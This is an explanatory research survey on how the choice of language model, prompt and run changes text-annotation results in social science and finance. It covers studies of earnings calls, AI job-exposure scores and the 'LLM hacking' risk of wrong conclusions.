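This arithmetic assumes that every text has a correct label. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, question that assumption. They had 13 models and three human coders, all PhD students, relabel 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with each other far more on texts where the human coders also disagreed. On the seven tasks with higher human reliability, the models matched a human coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, but only 66% when they disagreed.

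Some of the apparent low sensitivity may therefore come from reasonable readings of unclear text. A clearer codebook can help. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, chance-corrected agreement between the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also moved closer to the human coders, although two of the weaker ones did worse. The models in the Russian television study might likewise have disagreed less if attribution had been defined more precisely.

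Even if no label is strictly wrong, ambiguous texts can still change a comparison, as party B's 60 dry remarks did in the earlier example. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the range of results that the ambiguous texts allow. Suppose 25% of party A's statements and 15% of party B's are clear attacks, and another 10% of each party's statements are ambiguous. Party A's share of attacks is then between 25% and 35%, and party B's is between 15% and 25%. The difference could be from 0 to 20 points, depending on how a coder reads the ambiguous statements.

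## How far models from different vendors disagree on the same text

Yang and Wang's reanalyses suggest that models from different vendors can score the same text differently, so switching vendors could change a study's measurements. They covered only two studies, though, and only open-weight models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave the same texts to models from seven vendors and asked for thirteen measures common in accounting and finance research.

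The texts came from earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's latest results and then answer analysts' questions. Boustanifar and Mansouri used the executives' answers from 1,946 calls held in 2024 by 501 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The answers average about 3,900 words per call.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and a DeepSeek model called "deepseek-chat", a name that doesn't include a date. All are cheap models, which researchers tend to use when they have many texts to score. Every model received the same prompts at a temperature of 0 and returned a score, a confidence level and a short justification.

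The measures include sentiment, uncertainty, how clearly managers answer, climate risk, political risk, and corporate culture, which has five components, including innovation and integrity. Two of the measures concern specificity, meaning how much the text refers to particular people, places, organisations, dates, durations, percentages and sums of money. One is an overall rating from 0 to 1 given by the model. The other is the specificity ratio, for which the model counted these references and divided by the number of words.

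### Rankings and levels

Boustanifar and Mansouri calculated the rank correlation between every pair of models on each measure. The average over all thirteen measures was 0.52. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two models with this correlation rank two randomly chosen calls in the same order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is about 83% for sentiment, the measure with the highest agreement, and 58% for the specificity ratio, the measure with the lowest.

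They also divided the variation in scores into three parts, using the equation

score = overall average + text effect + model effect + combination effect

The text effect is how far a call's average score across all the models is above or below the overall average. The model effect is how far a model's average score across all the calls is above or below the overall average. The combination effect is the rest of the difference between a model's score for a call and the overall average. Suppose the overall average uncertainty score is 0.50, the text effect for one call is 0.10, and the model effect for one model is 0.20. Together, these predict a score of 0.80. If the model gives the call 0.75, the combination effect is −0.05.

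| Measure | Mean rank correlation | Variation from text | Variation from model | Variation from combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| Innovation | 0.76 | 52.0% | 24.6% | 23.4% |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.9% |
| Climate risk | 0.58 | 58.5% | 10.1% | 31.4% |
| Specificity, overall rating | 0.54 | 42.4% | 15.0% | 42.6% |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 25.5% | 29.1% | 45.4% |
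| Political risk (five models) | 0.52 | 47.9% | 4.9% | 47.2% |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 12.8% | 58.8% | 28.4% |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 3.9% | 68.3% | 27.9% |
| Average of all thirteen | 0.52 | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.2% |

On average, only about a third of the variation came from differences between texts that the models agreed on. One of the other two parts, the model effect, shifts all of a model's scores equally, so it doesn't change comparisons between companies. It does matter when a researcher counts the calls above a fixed score or compares results with a study that used another model. For uncertainty, for example, the models ranked calls fairly similarly, but most of the variation came from how high each model scored in general.

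The combination effect changes the order of the companies, so it can change the result of a comparison or regression even within one study. It is the larger problem for political risk, where the models gave similar scores on average but often disagreed about which calls involved more risk.

Some of the combination effect may be ordinary variation between runs, which the analysis can't separate from lasting differences between models because it uses one score per model for each call and measure. Six of the seven models also ran through OpenRouter, where Higton and colleagues found that labels vary even at a temperature of 0. The model effect isn't due to vendor alone, because the models also differ in size. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, has a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B.

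The models' stated confidence did not help identify reliable scores. About 30% of all scores came with a confidence of exactly 0.80. When Boustanifar and Mansouri kept only the calls on which both models in a pair were at or above their own median confidence, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48. Stricter cut-offs lowered it further.

The seven models agreed closely with each other on sentiment, but the average of their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with an older measure. Finance researchers often calculate that measure by counting positive and negative words from a standard list. The models may well be better, because word lists miss context, but a study that replaces word counts with model scores is using a different variable.

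### Political risk and invented word counts

Under the political risk prompt, a model should return exactly 0 if the text makes no explicit reference to political risk. Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen returned 0 for more than 99% of the calls. The other five models gave nonzero scores to between 12% and 42% of them. A researcher who had used only Claude 3 Haiku would have concluded that executives almost never mentioned political risk during a presidential election year. Boustanifar and Mansouri left both models out of their later analyses of this measure, so the correlation of 0.52 does not include the worst disagreement.

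In a November 2024 call, for example, executives of the electronics retailer Best Buy discussed how import tariffs might affect prices. GPT-4o mini gave the call a political risk score of 0.75 and cited the remark that "tariffs are very complex". Qwen gave it 0, although its justification also mentioned the discussion of tariffs.

Boustanifar and Mansouri's prompt lists tariffs, along with elections and sanctions, as examples of explicit references to political risk, so Qwen's score contradicts the definition it received. They conclude that the two models had different implicit definitions of political risk, but the score looks more like a failure to follow instructions than a defensible alternative reading. Reading a few dozen justifications for scores of 0 would probably have exposed the problem.

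The specificity ratio failed for a different reason, as the models counted very different numbers of specific references. The median per call ranged from 12 for GPT-4o mini to 100 for Gemini. Conventional software that applies a similar rule found that specific references made up about 1.3% of the words, or roughly 50 in a typical call. The ratio should have been the easiest measure to agree on, since the prompt lists the seven kinds of reference to count and gives rules for counting them. For example, "Apple Inc." and "$10 million" each count as one item.

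The models were even worse at counting the total number of words. The totals they reported, or that their ratios implied, ranged from about a tenth of the true number for DeepSeek and Qwen to more than twice that number for GPT-4o mini. According to its responses, DeepSeek estimated the total by dividing the number of characters by 4.5.

Suppose a text has 3,900 words and all the models correctly find the same 50 specific items. The ratio of specific items to words should be 0.013. A model that puts the total at 390 words gets 0.128, while one that puts it at 7,800 gets 0.006. The first score is 20 times the second only because the models disagree on the word count.

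When Boustanifar and Mansouri replaced the models' word totals with the true ones, the mean correlation for the ratio rose from 0.23 to 0.47. Researchers can easily avoid this part of the disagreement by asking the model to list the items and doing the counting and division with ordinary code, which counts words exactly.

### What happened to the regressions

Boustanifar and Mansouri next tested how the choice of model affects a typical finance result. They ran a separate regression for each model and measure, with the same controls, to see whether the measure was related to the company's abnormal return. The abnormal return is the change in the company's share price over the day of the call and the next trading day, beyond what market movements would predict.

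The coefficients in the table show the difference in return, in percentage points, that goes with a score one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | Lowest coefficient | Highest coefficient | Models with a significant result (5% level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.9 (Qwen) | 1.4 (Gemini) | 7 of 7 |
| Uncertainty | −1.1 (Claude) | −0.4 (Gemini, DeepSeek) | 7 of 7 |
| Corporate culture | 0.2 (Qwen) | 0.5 (Gemini, GPT) | 6 of 7 |
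| Specificity ratio | −0.1 (Qwen) | 0.4 (Mistral, GPT) | 2 of 7 |
| Management clarity | −0.1 (Qwen, DeepSeek) | 0.3 (Llama) | 1 of 7 |
| Climate risk | −0.4 (Qwen) | 0.2 (Mistral) | 1 of 7 |

With all seven models, more positive calls went with higher returns and more uncertain calls with lower returns, but the size of the relationship depended on the model. Claude's uncertainty scores gave a coefficient more than twice as large as Gemini's. Formal tests rejected equal coefficients across the seven models for uncertainty and sentiment, but not for corporate culture.

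For the last three measures in the table, the choice of model determined whether there was a significant result. With Qwen's scores, companies whose executives talked more about climate risk had significantly lower returns, but none of the other six models produced a significant result.

In Boustanifar and Mansouri's results, the sign of a measure's coefficient can change with the vendor, but no measure has a significantly positive coefficient from one model and a significantly negative one from another. Their claim that three researchers using different vendors could report a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect for the same measure is therefore true only of the signs. When the results differed, usually one model's was significant and another's was not. Their main table contains 89 regressions using model scores, so if no measure were related to returns, four or five would be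 significant at the 5% level by chance. The results for climate risk and management clarity, each significant with only one model, are therefore weak evidence of a real relationship with returns.

These changes came from the way the models ordered and spaced the calls, not from differences in the general level of their scores.

The models may also have disagreed because some had learned from news about the calls and the share price movements that followed. Gemini's training data ran to January 2025, after the last call in the sample, while the data for four of the other models ended in 2023. If this knowledge had driven the disagreement, models with similar cut-off dates should have agreed more. But the scores from GPT-4o mini and Mistral, which had the same cut-off date, had an average correlation of 0.62, the same as their average correlation with Gemini's.

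### How much newer models narrowed the gap

The seven models are well behind the current ones, so Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated part of the study in September 2026 with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, using the same prompts to score a random sample of 250 calls on three measures.

| Measure | Correlation between the older GPT and Gemini models | Correlation between the newer ones |
|---|---|---|
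| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Management clarity | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Sentiment had little room to improve. The rise for management clarity is small enough that chance could explain it in a sample of 250 calls. The specificity ratio improved much more, mainly because the newer models were better at the task. Their word totals ranged from about half the true number to the true number. Their item counts correlated at 0.75, compared with an average of 0.43 across the seven older models. Both also moved closer to the conventional software's ratio, Gemini from 0.44 to 0.65 and GPT from 0.52 to 0.57.

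This comparison probably understates the disagreement that would remain across all seven vendors, because the older GPT and Gemini models already agreed with each other more than the average pair did on all three measures. The test also leaves out political risk and integrity, so it doesn't show whether newer models from Anthropic and Alibaba still return 0 for nearly every call.

### Scores for how exposed jobs are to AI

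Economists who study AI's effect on employment face a similar problem, because many of them use language models to decide which jobs AI could affect. A widely used method, from a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues, starts with short descriptions of work tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. Each task is labelled "no", "yes" or "yes, but only with additional software", depending on whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. An occupation's exposure score is the average of its tasks' labels. People assigned the labels for one version of the scores, and GPT-4 assigned them for another.

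Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied this method to identical tasks with three newer models and found a 3.6-fold difference in mean exposure. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, identify the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. They report that mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 and that pairs of models agreed on 57% to 73% of task labels.

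In the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, Gemini gave the lowest overall estimates of jobs' exposure to AI and Claude gave the highest. The disagreement was much larger for some occupations. Economists were 10% exposed according to the original GPT-4 scores, just over 50% according to GPT-5 and 80% according to Claude.

Much of the disagreement must come from one model labelling more tasks as exposed overall. If all tasks count equally, two models whose mean scores differ by 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 must score at least 37% of the tasks differently. But Yin says in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* that the models' rankings of occupations "barely correlate with each other", which a difference in overall level would not explain. Claude, for example, ranks accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranks them much lower.

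The models disagree even more on how many occupations are at high risk. One model put 3% of occupations in this group and another put 51%, according to Northwestern University. A count above a cut-off can change greatly when many scores lie close to it. If one model scores 40% of occupations between 0.45 and 0.50, a second model that scores everything 0.05 higher puts nearly all of them above a cut-off of 0.50.

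Yin also summarised the study in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), which gives 14% to 51% as the range for the share of occupations with high direct exposure. Elsewhere the same range describes mean exposure, so anyone quoting it needs to check which quantity it refers to.

#### Effects on the employment estimates

Yin and colleagues then used the scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how outcomes changed for more and less exposed groups. In the analysis of individual workers, the largest coefficient was 2.4 times the smallest. For US counties, the estimate ranged from significantly negative to insignificantly positive, depending on which model had scored the occupations. The Financial Times reports that exposure had a weak negative effect on employment with the original GPT-4 scores and a weak positive one with Gemini's.

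A coefficient gives the effect per unit of exposure, so its size depends on how widely the scores spread. If one model's scores are half as spread out as another's but otherwise the same, its coefficient will be twice as large, even though both models rank every occupation the same way. Part of a 2.4-fold difference could arise this way unless the scores are first put on a common scale. Stretching or shifting the scale can't reverse a sign, so the county result depends on differences in how the models ordered or spaced the occupations.

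In the county analyses, a researcher would have reported job losses with one model and found no clear effect with another. The two results do not support opposite conclusions, because an insignificant positive estimate is also compatible with no effect or a small negative one.

#### Comparisons with other studies

Large gaps between models' exposure scores appeared soon after researchers began using models to score occupations. In *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023), three models scored 1,606 Chinese occupations. The mean score was 0.44 with GLM, 0.24 with GPT-4 and 0.18 with InternLM.

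A British study found more agreement about rankings. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models from three vendors rate 44 work activities in 25 groups of occupations. They combined the ratings with survey answers from workers about which activities mattered in their jobs. The share of British jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, a gap much like the one between Yin's models. But rank correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, so the models largely agreed about which work was more exposed.

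Henseke and colleagues also compared sources of variation. The figures below measure how consistently two sets of ratings order the same activities, with 1 meaning perfect consistency.

| What changed | Consistency of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.96 |
| Only the random seed, GPT-4o | 0.89 |
| Wording of the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 0.84 |
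| Model version, Google | 0.75 |
| Vendor | 0.76 |

Switching between versions of Google's models changed the ranking about as much as switching vendors. Updating to a newer model from the same vendor can therefore cause the same problem as changing vendors, and some of the differences between the models Boustanifar and Mansouri used may come from the models' ages rather than their vendors.

The choice of model affected some of Henseke and colleagues' estimates more than others. After 2022, hourly pay in more exposed occupations fell by about 2% relative to less exposed ones, and all nine models gave nearly the same figure. (The decline had begun before ChatGPT, so it does not measure an effect of AI.) The models disagreed much more in the analysis of online job adverts once it controlled for how easily people could do each job from home. Seven gave a significant positive relationship between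 exposure and new adverts, and the other two gave small negative ones.

Exposed jobs are mostly jobs that people can do from home, and the correlation between exposure and the ability to work from home was 0.82 across occupations. Controlling for remote work removes most of the differences in exposure that the models agree on, so the estimate depends heavily on the smaller differences where they disagree. The same could happen in any study that controls for something closely related to the labels.

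### Whether vague concepts explain the disagreement

Some disagreement may come from an ambiguous question rather than from the models. Yin argues in IZA World of Labor that the gaps may reflect real uncertainty about what "exposure" means. It could mean that AI can do part of a job, that it makes workers more productive or that the job will disappear. On this view, seven models asked about "integrity" apply different definitions, so changing the model changes the definition being used.

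The Financial Times notes that Claude gave high exposure scores to many jobs that involve supervising other people, from chief executives to factory supervisors, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. This suggests that the models applied different standards for what counts as helping with a task, since random mistakes would not be concentrated in one kind of work.

Henseke and colleagues tested the role of the definition more directly by replacing their own instructions, which asked for probabilities and used a time saving of 25%, with the original rubric from Eloundou and colleagues, which asks for a single category and uses 50%. The same model's ratings under the two rubrics correlated at only 0.57, lower than for any pair of the nine models under a common rubric, so changing the rubric altered the ranking more than changing the model did. The time threshold was not the main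 cause. Raising it from 25% to 50% in their own prompt cut the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 from 29% to 4%, but the correlation between the two rankings was still 0.90.

Boustanifar and Mansouri argue that vague prompts don't fully explain why models disagree, and their best evidence is the specificity ratio. The prompts for the ratio and the overall specificity rating name the same seven kinds of reference, but only the ratio's prompt gives an exact rule. The correlation between models was 0.23 for the ratio, lower than the 0.54 for the overall rating. If vagueness were the main cause of disagreement, the exact rule should have raised the correlation.

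This shows that a precise definition is not enough to make models agree, but vagueness may still matter elsewhere. The exact rule also made the task harder, because the models had to count thousands of words, which they did badly. Even with the true word counts, the correlation was only 0.47, so the models still disagreed about which items to count. Some of that disagreement could still come from vagueness, since it is unclear whether a rule that counts "dates" includes "next quarter". The newer models agreed more under the same rule, which suggests that ability also affects agreement.

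In a second test, Boustanifar and Mansouri checked whether people also found the same calls ambiguous. If a call is unclear, analysts should make more varied forecasts after hearing it, and investors should disagree more about the company's value. They averaged the models' disagreement on each call over all thirteen measures and tested whether this average predicted the spread of analysts' forecasts, the error in their average forecast, the gap between buying and selling prices, trading volume, or the variance of returns. It had no significant relationship with any of them.

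The second test is weaker than the first because many of the measures have little to do with a company's value. A call can be ambiguous about teamwork or respect without making next quarter's earnings harder to predict. Averaging over all thirteen measures could also hide a relationship that exists for only one or two, such as uncertainty. The models also disagreed more on calls with more forward-looking language, which suggests that ambiguity plays a role, since such language often consists of expectations and conditional statements. But all the characteristics examined, including which measure the models were scoring, explained only about 20% of the variation in disagreement.

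Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink provide the strongest case that a detailed definition can make models agree. They measured how easily developers could train AI to do each O\*NET task through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results. Their rubric gives 0 to any task that needs a physical body and scores the rest on eight separate points, such as whether the result can be checked automatically. Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores for occupations correlated at 0.97 with GPT-5.6 Luna's and also with GLM-5.3's, and the three models' mean scores were between 29 and 33 out of 100.

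Part of this agreement comes from the first question. About 44% of tasks got 0 because they were physical, and the models agreed on this question for at least 93.6% of tasks. If two models both score dishwashers and stonemasons near 0, their scores will correlate highly even if they disagree about accountants and lawyers. This effect can be large. The study's index had a correlation of 0.91 with one of Eloundou and colleagues' measures over all tasks, but only 0.38 after Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed the physical ones. Their models were also newer than Yin's, so the high agreement can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

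Differences in definition probably account for much of the disagreement about exposure to AI, where changing the rubric had a large effect, but they do not explain a score of 0 for a discussion of tariffs under a prompt that names tariffs, or a word count that is wrong by a factor of ten. A researcher can distinguish unclear definitions from model errors by giving the same instructions and a sample of the texts to two or more trained people. If the people also disagree, the instructions need to be clearer. If the people agree with each other and the models do not, one or more of the models is making errors, and a clearer definition may not fix them.

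## How often the choice of model, prompt or run changes a conclusion

In Boustanifar and Mansouri's regressions, the choice of vendor sometimes affected whether a relationship was significant, but they studied only one kind of text. Baumann and colleagues tried to estimate how often this happens across the social sciences. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets that already had human labels. The texts include tweets, news articles, party manifestos, survey answers and essays by eleven-year-olds.

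They had 18 models label the texts at a temperature of 0, with five to seven prompts for each task. Sixteen were open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. About a third of the prompts were paraphrases of other prompts. The models produced 13 million labels in total.

Each of the 2,361 hypotheses divides a set of texts into two groups and asks whether a label is more common in one of them. For example, do Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones? Baumann and colleagues ran a logistic regression with the human labels, repeated it with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and compared the results at the 5% significance level. They distinguish four errors:

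- A Type I error is a significant difference in the model's labels where the human labels show none.
- A Type II error is a failure to find a difference that is significant in the human labels.
- A Type S error is a significant difference in the wrong direction.
- A Type M error is a significant difference in the right direction but of the wrong size.

They calculate the risk of "LLM hacking", a wrong conclusion caused by the choice of configuration, from the first three errors:

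risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2

The Type I rate covers hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, and the other two rates cover hypotheses with a significant difference. The formula therefore averages the error rates for these two kinds of hypothesis.

| Source of labels | Type I | Type II | Type S | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
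| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time. The smallest models were therefore no better than ignoring the texts and always reporting no difference. That approach has a risk of exactly 50%, because it is right about every hypothesis where there is no real difference and wrong about every one where there is.

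The risk varied widely between tasks. For GPT-4o, it was 2% for detecting humour, 14% for economic ideology in British manifestos and 49% for the political leaning of news articles. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by about 40% on average. Only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the estimate from human labels.

### Choosing a configuration to get a result

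Baumann and colleagues also measured how often each wrong result was feasible, meaning at least one configuration produced it. The last column in the table includes only cases where the same model gave the wrong result with at least two prompts.

| Wrong result | Any of the 18 models | Seven strongest models | Seven strongest, two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 94.4% | 69.7% | 59.0% |
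| Real difference hidden | 98.1% | 68.1% | 61.4% |
| Real difference reversed | 68.1% | 19.9% | 13.3% |

These rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. With 18 models and five prompts, a researcher has 90 attempts at finding a false positive. If the attempts were independent and each had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99% of hypotheses. With only the seven strongest models, the researcher would have 35 attempts and the figure would be 83%. A rate of 94.4% therefore shows that manipulation is easy, not that any single model is unreliable. Manipulation is also cheap. Baumann and colleagues paid OpenAI about $520 to label all 37 tasks with two models and several prompts, and to collect the models' confidence in their labels.

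If reviewers insist on a strong model, reversing a result is much harder than creating or hiding one. When the result also had to appear with a second prompt, false positives were still possible for 59% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference.

### Repeating the same request

Wang and Wang repeated identical requests, running each task 50 times over 50 days from December 2024 to February 2025, at a temperature of 0 but with a new seed each time. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, but only one or two of these for most tasks. The five kinds of task were classification, sentiment analysis, summarisation, answering questions and predicting earnings. The texts came from annual reports, Federal Reserve statements, financial news and earnings calls.

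The table gives some of the results. Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of labels. The differences in length and forecasts are averages over pairs of runs.

| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence is about the future | Fleiss' kappa | 0.93 | 0.97 | Not tested |
| Federal Reserve statements, five categories | Fleiss' kappa | 0.91 | 0.86 | Not tested |
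| Length of answers to analysts' questions | Difference | 14.9% | 8.2% | Not tested |
| Forecast of a company's earnings | Difference | 9.9% | 6.2% | 2.1% |

Sentiment labels were also very stable, with GPT-4o mini's runs agreeing on more than 97.5% of them. GPT-4o mini gave the same label in all 50 runs to 96% of sentences in the task with two categories, but to only 56% of sentences from the Federal Reserve statements.

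Wang and Wang compared language model labels with those of human experts on more than 4,000 sentences from financial news. Where the experts disagreed, a model's runs still agreed with each other on 96.8% to 98.3% of labels.

#### The simulation

To see how variation between runs affects a regression, Wang and Wang used the length of the summaries that GPT-4o mini wrote of sections from 1,000 annual reports. They divided each summary's length by the length of the original section, then simulated a study in three steps:

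1. For each document, they picked one of its 50 summary lengths at random. They did this 1,001 times, which gave 1,001 artificial runs.
2. They treated one of these runs as the truth and generated an outcome that depended weakly on it.
3. They estimated the relationship with the true run and with each of the other 1,000, and compared the conclusions.

Repeating the procedure 10,000 times produced 10 million regressions. The conclusion about significance was correct in 97.35% of them, and no significant effect had the wrong sign.

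Wang and Wang's choice of variable probably helped. They divided the length of each summary by the length of the original section, which makes the measure more stable because the original length is the same in every run and varies between companies. Raw summary lengths from two runs had a correlation of only about 0.65 to 0.7, and using them would probably have shrunk the estimated effect by about a third because of the noise. The simulation also used a continuous measure, so it doesn't directly show what happens when categories change between runs.

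### Why both results can be right

Besides varying different things, the two studies judged their results by different standards.

| | Baumann and colleagues | Wang and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Model and prompt | Run |
| Models | 18, from four vendors | 3, all from OpenAI |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 |
| Standard for a correct conclusion | Human labels | One of the model's own runs |
| Wrong conclusions | 31% to 50%, depending on the model | 2.65% |

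Suppose a model labels party B's 60 dry remarks "negative" in all 50 runs, while human coders label them "other". Party B is then more negative according to every run, but party A is more negative according to the human labels. All 50 runs are correct by Wang and Wang's standard, because they match each other, but wrong by Baumann and colleagues' standard, because they contradict the result from the human labels.

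Wang and Wang's reassurance about "G-hacking" therefore applies only to researchers who rerun the same request. Someone who can't get the result they want that way can switch models or reword the prompt, which Baumann and colleagues found to be far more effective. Wang and Wang also noticed that their models sometimes assigned the categories in different proportions, and they took this as a sign that the models differed in accuracy, which their study was not designed to measure.

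### Objections to the 31% figure

#### The human result is an estimate

A regression with human labels can also give the wrong answer, because the sample may be unrepresentative or the labels may contain mistakes. Baumann and colleagues addressed the first problem by estimating, for each hypothesis, the probability that a difference exists in the wider population. They drew 1,000 sets of "true" answers using these probabilities and recalculated the risk for each set. The average risk changed little, but the rate of false positives rose and the rate of missed differences fell, because some weak differences in the human labels now counted as chance results.

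This check doesn't account for mistakes in the labels. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but for many tasks only one person had labelled each text, so there was no disagreement to find. They acknowledge that the real risk could therefore be higher or lower.

Removing disputed texts may also have made the test easier for the models, because Nakamura and colleagues found most of the disagreement between models and people in these texts. On a full collection, a model's conclusions might differ from those of human coders more often, although it would be less clear which were wrong.

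#### Results can cross the threshold by chance

P-values of 0.04 and 0.06 reflect almost the same evidence, but only the first counts as significant, so a few different labels can reverse the conclusion. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the false positive rate approached 70% when the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05.

They responded by testing whether the two coefficients differed from each other, whatever their p-values. They combined the human and model labels in one regression:

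logit P(label) = α + βx + γs + δ(x × s)

Here x is the group a text belongs to, and s shows whether the label came from a person or the model. If δ differs significantly from zero, the human and model labels give different estimates of the difference between the groups. For GPT-4o, δ differed significantly from zero for 61% of the wrong conclusions and 28% of the correct ones.

The remaining 39% of GPT-4o's wrong conclusions could be small shifts around the threshold. Counting only clear disagreements lowers its risk from 31% to roughly 19%, which is still substantial. The 19% figure is probably an underestimate, because a test can miss a real disagreement, especially in a small dataset.

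#### All configurations count equally

Baumann and colleagues weighted every configuration equally because they did not want to guess which ones researchers prefer. The equal weighting has little effect on the main figure, since the strongest models had similar risks. GPT models appeared in more than 80% of the 93 studies they reviewed, and GPT-4o alone had a risk of 31.2%.

The risk formula gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. With GPT-4o's error rates, the risk would be 28% if only a fifth of the hypotheses involved a real difference, and 34% if four-fifths did. The mix matters much more for significant results, which are mostly what readers see. If half of the hypotheses involved a real difference, about 32% of the significant results would be false or have the wrong sign. If only a fifth did, the figure would be about 63%, compared with 20% for an ordinary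 study with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

About half of the hypotheses also came from an automatic procedure that split texts by length, at random, or by whether they contained a certain word. It chose some of the words because they separated the categories well. A model's mistakes can't be related to a random split except by chance, so those hypotheses should produce few false positives. Splits by keyword could produce many if the model reacts to the word itself. It is hard to tell whether the average would be higher or lower for questions researchers chose themselves.

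#### The models are old

All 18 models date from 2024 or 2025. Baumann and colleagues expected the problem to persist because increasing model size brought diminishing gains. For Llama, moving from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters reduced the risk by about 14 percentage points, but moving from 8 billion to 70 billion reduced it by only 5.

A comparison of model sizes within one generation is weak evidence about later generations. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with human coders about as often as the human coders agreed with each other. This suggests that 31% is too high for current models, at least on tasks with clear instructions. A new figure can't be calculated from this finding, because even a few mistakes can change a conclusion if they are concentrated in one group.

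### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues used another regression to find which features of a study were associated with wrong conclusions. The table shows each feature's share of the variation that the regression explained.

| Feature | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether there was a significant difference | 56.6% |
| Task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
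| The model's performance (F1) | 7.7% |
| Which model it was | 2.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.1% |
| Detailed or short prompt | 0.01% |

All these features together explained only 15.4% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong, so knowing them would give a researcher little idea whether a particular conclusion was correct. The task therefore accounts for about 3% of the total variation and F1 for about 1%. These shares may also depend on a few datasets, since two tasks, each with more than 40 categories, together supplied nearly two-thirds of the analyses that Baumann and colleagues list by task.

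The regression accounted only for whether a prompt was detailed and whether it contained examples, not for how it was worded, so the small share for prompts need not conflict with the finding that rewording a prompt can change a result. The regression also held F1 constant, which removes any benefit a better prompt has through better labels. Wording clearly affected F1, since a model's best and worst prompts differed by more than 10 points on average.

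The risk could be high even when F1 was high. When the task was to identify whether a child's essay mentioned being a housewife, some configurations had an F1 of 0.93 and a risk of 50%.

Baumann and colleagues also report that the risk was unrelated to how well human annotators agreed, and they warn researchers not to treat high agreement as evidence that a model is safe to use. The warning is reasonable, but this test gives it little support. Only five tasks had a known agreement score below 1, partly because the disputed texts had already been removed.

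### Advice that works for one model but not another

Guides to labelling often recommend putting examples in the prompt, and Baumann and colleagues do too. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested this and other common advice on six open-weight models, with between 20 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models labelled political texts for four tasks:

- how far speakers in meetings of EU finance ministers approved of a proposal, on a five-point scale
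- whether sentences from the European Parliament described environmental damage, and how specific and close to home it was
- whether American newspaper articles suggested that the economy was doing well or badly
- which of eight topics a speech in New Zealand's parliament was about

No model was best at everything, and the winner on a task often depended on the measure.

| Task | Highest F1 | Highest Cohen's kappa |
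|---|---|---|
| Approval | Llama 3.1 (0.43) | GPT OSS (0.29) |
| Environmental damage | Qwen 3 (0.72) | DeepSeek R1 (0.64) |
| Economic news | DeepSeek R1 (0.74) | DeepSeek R1 (0.47) |
| Topic | GPT OSS (0.36) | Qwen 3 (0.39) |

Including examples in the prompt raised DeepSeek R1's average F1 by about 0.05 but lowered it by about 0.04 for GPT OSS and 0.03 for Qwen 3, which had been the two strongest models without them. Other prompting advice was equally uneven. On environmental damage, asking Llama 3.1 to reason step by step raised its F1 from 0.57 to 0.64, while telling it to act as an expert political scientist lowered it to 0.23. The expert role improved DeepSeek R1 on average, so a researcher who tested it only on that model would have given bad advice to someone using Llama.

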